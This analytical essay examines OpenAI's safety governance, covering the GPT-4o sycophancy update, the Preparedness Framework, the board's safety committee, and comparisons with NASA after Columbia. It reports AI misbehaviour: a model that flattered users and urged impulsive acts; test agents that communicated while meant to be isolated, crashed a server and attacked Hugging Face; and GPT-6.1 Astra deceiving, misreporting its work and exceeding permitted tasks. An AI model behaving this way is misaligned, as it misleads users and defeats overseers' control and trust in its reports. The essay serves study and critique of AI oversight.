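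OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to measure whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning and replaced him with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. By April 2025 Candela had also left the post. He said he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team because he wanted to build things again after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over its governance.

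In February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

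The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both describe separate people in charge of separate risks. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together, although on OpenAI's account Jain should. This matters when risks combine, as they would if a model that is good at hacking also tried to escape its testers' control. Specialists might each find their part of the danger tolerable, so someone would have to judge the two parts together.

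The number of departures is easier to establish than the reasons for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety remained, according to Fortune (2024). He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". He had left because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Those who left in the summer of 2026 included Achiam; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Leike, Brundage and Kokotajlo explained their reasons publicly, but that does not show that the others agreed with them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* argues that it would be unfair to infer a shared disagreement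 without evidence connecting the decisions.

Turnover can weaken a safety head's authority, whatever the motives for it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gets real authority from knowing more than the superior. Candela led Preparedness for less than a year and Scandinaro for about six months, if the *Financial Times* is right. A new head knows little about earlier tests or what the company promised after them. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept those promises.

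### The reorganisation of July 2026

When Heidecke left, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems and reported to her. According to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, though this is less well documented.

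Chen explained the change in a staff memo, which Wired saw and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, and therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He said in a statement to Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

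Chen's argument is strongest for problems that arise during training. If a model is learning to hide its mistakes, a safety researcher on the project can propose a change to the training. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can ask only for a delay, a filter or a cancellation, and all three are more disruptive by then. Fast releases make this worse by leaving the reviewer less time. Safety staff who work with the developers also learn things about a model that the developers might not think to put in a report.

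The argument for a separate safety team rests on what happens when safety staff and developers disagree. Tom's Guide describes an independent safety team as a counterweight to people whose job is to make a model faster and more capable. To be a counterweight, the team needs a manager who has nothing to lose from a delay. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so if a safety team asks for three more weeks of tests, she has to weigh that against the progress of her other teams. She may well side with the safety team, but it still has to persuade someone with a stake in the other side, who in Fama and Jensen's terms holds both decision management and decision control.

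It is not clear how much independence OpenAI's safety teams lost in July, when the company placed them under a research lead. It had done the same thing less than two years earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, so the teams had not been fully separate before. The effects of the July change are also hard to judge. Later that month OpenAI discovered that its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this came too soon after the change to blame it on the new reporting lines.

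Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by November 2026 the company required one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before it went to customers. The company wrote that these requirements slowed its releases, and that it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This looks like the early influence Chen had promised.

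David Robinson, who worked on the safety systems team and had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026, around the time that OpenAI dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development above safety. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

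### NASA after the Columbia accident

Robinson also urged AI companies to use more safety expertise from other fields. NASA had to choose between integration and separation after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area while the shuttle was in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue the requests.

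The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety. The safety staff relied on the programme for their resources and lacked the means to carry out detailed analyses of their own. Cost and schedule could therefore influence their judgement without anyone intending it. A safety team that must ask research executives for chips is in a fairly similar position.

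The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The investigators separately recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

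NASA adopted the principle but changed the design. It first gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers outside the programme's chain of command. A few years later it divided the authority between engineering, safety and health officials, and ran much of it through its regional centres. These officials do not depend on a programme for funding. A programme manager still accepts the residual risk, but first needs the officials' formal agreement, and an unresolved dispute can go to the head of the agency. NASA also created an engineering and safety centre with a budget for its own tests and analyses.

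The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68 per cent. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so nobody can isolate the effect of the new authority.

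The investigators wanted the people who set requirements, grant exceptions and confirm readiness to be separate from the shuttle programme. They did not propose removing other engineers from it, because early knowledge of the design was as valuable there as Chen says it is for AI. OpenAI could still apply this reasoning by putting safety researchers on every model project and having an executive with no responsibility for launches manage the people who judge the results and give them their own compute. Chen's argument supports putting researchers on the projects and does not count against managing the evaluators separately.

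The comparison fails in several places. The shuttle had written technical requirements, including a ban on shedding debris that could damage it, so an independent engineer could see when managers were making an exception. AI developers have few such settled requirements, and an independent authority would have to write many of them itself. Superalignment was also a research team studying systems that did not exist yet, which is a different job from the one the investigators had in mind. A rule about who certifies a launch cannot determine how much a company should spend on such research.

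Funding is the hardest part to copy. Congress funds NASA, so its headquarters does not depend on income from launches. Even so, the investigators found that headquarters had pressured the shuttle programme to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. OpenAI's chief executive has to raise money for the next model, largely from customers and investors, so a safety budget that he controls would face stronger pressure than NASA's. A closer equivalent would be for the Safety and Security Committee, the committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board that oversees safety decisions, to set a compute budget that the chief research officer could not cut from one quarter to the next.

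## GPT-4o: release dates and user ratings against testers' doubts

A safety team with enough computing power still needs time to test a model and executives who will act on its doubts. People disputed whether OpenAI provided either for GPT-4o, which launched on 13 May 2024 and became ChatGPT's default model. The launch date left one week for tests of catastrophic risk. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model despite some of its testers' doubts. The update made the model flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

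### The week of testing in May 2024

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was the first big model to go through its Preparedness team's new tests. Three people told the *Washington Post*, for a July 2024 article republished by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry because leadership had already set a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

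The staff expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were objecting to the procedure rather than to a danger they had found. Campbell's complaint about the GPT-4 test in India was also about procedure.

A member of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the *Post* a more favourable account. He confirmed that the tests took one week and said this was enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and discussed it with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety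 work, and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan gave the tests some influence, because an alarming result would have changed which model customers received. But it also protected the launch date, and it was of little use if a result was ambiguous. If a model did somewhat better than its predecessor on a few biology questions, testers would need time to find out whether this was chance and whether a skilled user could get more out of the model. Haste also tends to make testers underestimate a model, because they can easily miss an ability it has but will rarely find one it lacks.

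The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leadership, that the group would also have limited time. The group was in a similar position to Aghion and Tirole's thesis jury, which sees the work only once it is finished.

The group rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other categories, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The company published the card, a report on the model's testing, on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It also shows that the single week covered only part of the testing. More than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, had looked for weaknesses in successive versions since early March. They continued until late June, focusing on spoken conversation, which fits Held's statement about the features OpenAI held back.

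Later lawsuits make more serious accusations. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), complaints filed in November 2025 allege that Altman learned Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024 and ordered GPT-4o released the day before. They allege that this cut months of planned testing to a week. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that safety staff demanded more time and "Altman personally overruled them", as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

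No court has ruled on these claims. The Preparedness representative gave a milder account and said his team accepted a tight schedule in return for a fallback. In both accounts, leadership chose the date and the testers had to fit their work to it.

### What changed in training in April 2025

OpenAI explained the second decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update. Sycophancy here means that a model tries to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. The company wrote that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

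To update a model, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. They first train the model on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights given to these signals largely determine how the model behaves, so whoever sets them sets part of the model's objective, regardless of the company's published principles.

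The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user submits a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 90 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the engineers never asked for flattery and the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

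Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o before April 2025. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article on a method OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them, so the engineers kept using the method despite warnings from some staff that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe. Those employees were disputing the training objective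 itself, long before any decision about releasing a particular update.

### The evidence for and against the update

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for the *New York Times* after the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. A version known internally as HH did best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

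Return visits had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. He told the *Times* that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and that the tracking was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying that people come back to a product when it is useful.

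The offline evaluations, which use prepared questions instead of live users, also looked good. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a weapon. OpenAI also tested for some kinds of misbehaviour by the model, including deception, but mostly used the results to track progress. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In its published principles, OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

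The remaining check was hands-on use by experienced staff, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, reported a more specific objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

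Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but nobody recorded it in the formal test results. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But if the *Times* is right, the testers had identified the fault before the release, and "slightly off" understates what OpenAI could have known.

OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who approved the update, so it is unclear whether that person was also responsible for increasing return visits, the combination of roles that Fama and Jensen warned about.

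### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about its absurd flattery. When one user asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

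OpenAI published its first explanation on the Tuesday, admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called this explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's longer account three days later was much more candid about the testers and the decision to overrule them.

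The rollback did not remove the problem completely. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. HH was available for only a few days, but many of the disturbing conversations that the *Times* and the lawsuits describe went on for weeks or months, so most of them must have involved other versions of ChatGPT.

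### Why the favourable numbers prevailed

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn them in a trial with users, whether or not its answers are more honest. Leadership could easily have mistaken the user data for independent evidence that the training had worked, though much of it showed only that people liked being agreed with.

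The test also recorded people's immediate reactions, and averages can hide serious harm to a few. After releasing a later model, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If an update doubled the number to 14, the average approval rating would hardly move, and even if someone counted the cases, the increase could easily be due to chance.

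The testers who warned about HH could not say how much worse the model was or how many people it might affect. An executive who withheld it would have given up a measured gain in return visits to avoid a harm that nobody had measured. HH had also not exceeded any agreed limit, so leadership could reject the warning without breaking any rule.

A test for sycophancy would have changed this. Testers could, for example, ask a model to assess the same essay twice, with the user claiming to be proud of it the first time and to dislike it the second. The model is being sycophantic if its assessment follows the user's opinion, and testers can compare how often this happens in the old and new versions. They would have to agree beforehand on how large an increase should stop a release. Members of the Model Behavior team could also have turned their impressions into a measurement by comparing unlabelled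 answers from both versions and recording which ones flattered the user more.

Neither method would catch harm that builds up over weeks. To detect it, OpenAI would have had to follow the same users over time and ask about their wellbeing as well as their satisfaction. It had already done something similar with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the autumn of 2024 they analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them. But the finding was a good reason not to treat more frequent use as a sign that a new version was better for people.

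OpenAI could have postponed the launch and tested for the specific fault its staff were discussing, and neither account mentions a deadline that would have prevented this. But there were good reasons not to cancel the update on a vague warning alone. Expert testers have their own tastes, and cancelling an update whenever someone found it slightly off would give a small team a veto over what hundreds of millions of people use. Many users also valued GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes a man who says the model talked him out of suicide.

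### The rule that behaviour can block a launch

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (confidently inventing false information), deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

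This rule addresses the mistake of April 2025, since leadership can no longer dismiss a warning merely because it isn't quantitative. But OpenAI did not name anyone outside leadership who could invoke the rule, so a tester who dislikes a model's personality still has to persuade the people who want to release it. Nor did OpenAI explain how strong a qualitative signal has to be. By contrast, its procedure for catastrophic risks has defined categories and an advisory group.

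In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. OpenAI said GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Users protested, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, again putting users' approval ahead of a known fault in the model's behaviour. The new rule covered launches, so it may not have applied to bringing back an old model.

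In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 and gave declining traffic as the reason. However, The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

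By then a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and a killing. Eight states filed their own suits in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage dangerous trust. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these allegations. The early warnings about user signals could matter more in court than they did inside the company, because the outcome may depend partly on what OpenAI's staff knew.

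GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest later case of OpenAI stopping a release over a model's behaviour. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In OpenAI's own tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

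Deception is one of the problems OpenAI listed in 2025, so the decision fits the rule, although the company has not publicly linked the two. The decision was easier than the one about HH in one respect, because the evidence against Astra came from formal tests. There is still no public example of OpenAI blocking a model with good scores because of testers' doubts.

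## OpenAI's release procedure and the Astra models

OpenAI's written procedure for catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, is more detailed than its rule on sycophancy. It specifies who measures a risk, who gives advice and who decides. Events in 2026 tested the framework. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, the company released a very capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and then held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

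### From test results to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. It reaches "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

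Before a release, staff run automated tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as an attempt by human experts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. SAG then recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.

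The standard for this recommendation is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff set a target for each safeguard, but OpenAI, like the other developers, gives no figure for the residual risk it will accept, so two careful readers of the same report could disagree about whether the safeguards meet this standard.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, settles such disagreements. He makes the final decision on every release and accepts the residual risk. He also appoints SAG's chair and members for one-year terms, and the chair makes the group's decisions when needed. SAG cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice, because leadership may decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

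There is a reasonable case for giving the chief executive the last word. He answers for the whole company, whereas an advisory group with a veto could block a useful model without bearing any of the consequences. Advisers may also speak more freely when their advice is not binding. But the person who wants the release chooses his reviewers and decides each year whether to reappoint them, the arrangement Fama and Jensen warn against.

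The framework gives staff a modest protection against this. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details, so they could find out that leadership had overruled the group. OpenAI promises outsiders less information. It says it will publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but its list of what it will publish does not include SAG's advice.

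OpenAI can also lower its own standard. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the company may require less of its own models in that area. It must first establish that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The rationale is that a strict safeguard achieves little when the same help is available elsewhere. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, so it could change its objective in response to a competitor's carelessness without any outsider's agreement.

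### What changed after December 2023

OpenAI adopted the first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) a month after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman. Under that version, the chief executive already had the final decision and could act without SAG, and the board could overrule him. The company has since changed much of what surrounds that decision.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
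| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Choice of SAG members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Information for the board | Monthly report from the Preparedness team, and documents without having to ask | Visibility into processes, and reports on request |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
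| Persuasion | A tracked risk with its own levels | Covered by other policies |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Deprioritised |

OpenAI had a good technical reason for changing its release condition. Under the old version, testers repeated their capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. A model that refused to answer would score badly and look safe, although a determined attacker might still get round the refusal. The company called this approach flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately. The new method should give better evidence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a release meets the condition. Under the old rule, releasing a model still rated "high" after safeguards would have been a clear violation.

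The change in reporting matters more for the balance of power. The monthly report used to go to SAG, leadership and the board at the same time, so directors received the safety team's account without the chief executive choosing what they saw. That would have helped the directors of 2023, who complained that Altman had misinformed them about safety reviews. Under the current text, the committee can require reports from leadership, but it first has to know what to ask for. It may well still receive regular reports, but the framework no longer guarantees them.

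Outside checks became optional too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company also reviews and approves what outside assessors publish.

The removal of the persuasion category affects models like GPT-4o, whose highest rating was a borderline "medium" for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic update. The category would probably not have caught the sycophancy, because it measured how well a model could change people's minds rather than how readily it agreed with them. But its removal left SAG with no formal duty to examine how a chatbot influences its users.

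### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public benefit as well as returns for shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026) lists and checks one by one. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

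On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC became a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees how the corporation develops and releases models and can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. Fama and Jensen's separation of powers protects shareholders, whereas these conditions require the board to protect everyone else when safety is at stake.

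The protection applies only to decisions about safety and security, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. Releasing a model that could help hackers surely counts. But setting a quarterly compute budget for safety researchers, or releasing a chatbot update that flatters users, could be treated as ordinary business, and then directors may again weigh shareholders' interests. Whoever classifies a decision therefore has considerable influence over its outcome.

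It is also unclear what happens when the committee does nothing. Not For Private Gain describes the committee's contractual power as an approval right. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval for each release, it cannot release a model until the committee acts. If the committee only has the power to intervene, the chief executive's decision stands unless it does so. OpenAI has not published the contract that would show which is correct.

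### The Safety and Security Committee at work

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying the model, and that nobody had pushed back.

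The committee's delays and requests for data are the best public evidence that it has real authority. The requests may matter as much as the formal delays, because in Aghion and Tirole's model an uninformed superior can use them to rule out the worst outcome. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Leadership may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused the company little trouble.

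Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough. When the campaign published its report in early September 2026, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the corporation's. The directors on both boards included the two who had joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

The overlap lets directors who sit on both boards hear about product plans early and firsthand, and their safety duties are the same on each board. But they may have to reverse a decision they accepted as directors of the corporation, and they would do so on behalf of a nonprofit whose stake in that corporation is worth close to $200 billion.

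The critics' second complaint is that the committee's members work part-time and apparently without staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation, although the agreements require the corporation to provide people and resources. The nonprofit had no chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation "ensures safety". OpenAI may have assigned staff to the committee without announcing it, but if it has not, the committee relies on the people it oversees for most of what it knows.

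On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and called these figures subjective beliefs. He presented his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

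Christiano's arrival partly addresses Campbell's complaint that the board rebuilt after 2023 lacked safety experience. It may also meet one of the attorneys general's conditions, under which OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, since Christiano mentions no seat on the other board. A director with his knowledge can notice a weak or missing test that a generalist might overlook, but he still needs time and access to do so.

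### The Frontier Governance Framework and the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and how it handles catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, but the law lets the company choose who decides.

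The European code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about people's responsibilities. Signatories define who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who assures the board or a similar independent body that the work is adequate. This closely resembles the three lines model. Signatories also promise the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, the last of which the Superalignment team lacked. Neither the law nor the code gives safety staff a veto.

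Not For Private Gain calls the new Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. According to its comparison, the new framework does not commit OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, or make SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to customers, and says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

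OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework in force, so it did not formally withdraw these promises. A company facing fines has an understandable reason to limit the enforceable document to promises it is sure it can keep. But this means OpenAI risks a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its weaker promises, while its stronger ones remain voluntary under that law. Some critics had already claimed that the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, violated California's AI safety laws.

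### The decision to keep testing before the break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's own reports to identify several earlier occasions when staff could have stopped the tests. In May a team noticed that agents (copies of a model working independently on tasks) were exchanging messages when they should have been isolated, but did not recognise what this meant. On 27 June responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the attack.

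The advice and the resumption are documented, but it is not known who accepted the advice, who authorised the restart, or whether either decision went to SAG, the chief executive or the SSC. The word "advised" suggests that someone else had the formal right to stop the tests. If so, the responders had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because their view prevailed.

The Preparedness Framework may not have required anyone to refer the matter to someone more senior. Most of its steps lead to a decision about deployment, based on evidence from evaluations. It does require extra controls during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it, and safeguards against misalignment when employees use a model with High hacking ability on a large scale. Here the test itself was the dangerous activity, but testing an unreleased model does not clearly fit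 any of these cases.

More than a year earlier, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had pointed to a similar gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, writing that governance of advanced AI systems used inside the companies that build them "appears absent". They recommended that each company set up a team to monitor such use and a board to supervise decisions about it. Even their proposal concerned systems that a company makes available to its own people, so it might not have covered an evaluation during training unless the company interpreted it broadly.

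Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's own disclosures strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, though this is easier to say in hindsight. A hacking test is meant to show what a model will attack and how, so some odd behaviour is expected, and staff who stopped every test at the first surprise would learn very little. This is a fairly good defence of the June advice, but a weaker one of the restart on 7 July, because by then the agents had disabled part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company also acknowledged that its monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these evaluations.

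After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, investigators wanted people outside the programme to decide which events counted as anomalies. An official with a similar role at OpenAI could have asked in July whether the company understood the crash well enough to continue. The SSC might also have asked, if anyone had told it about the crash. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee the investigation, but has not disclosed what the committee knew before then.

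### Pauses in August and September

In August, as evidence grew that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking ability, OpenAI paused part of its training and testing. On 18 August it announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

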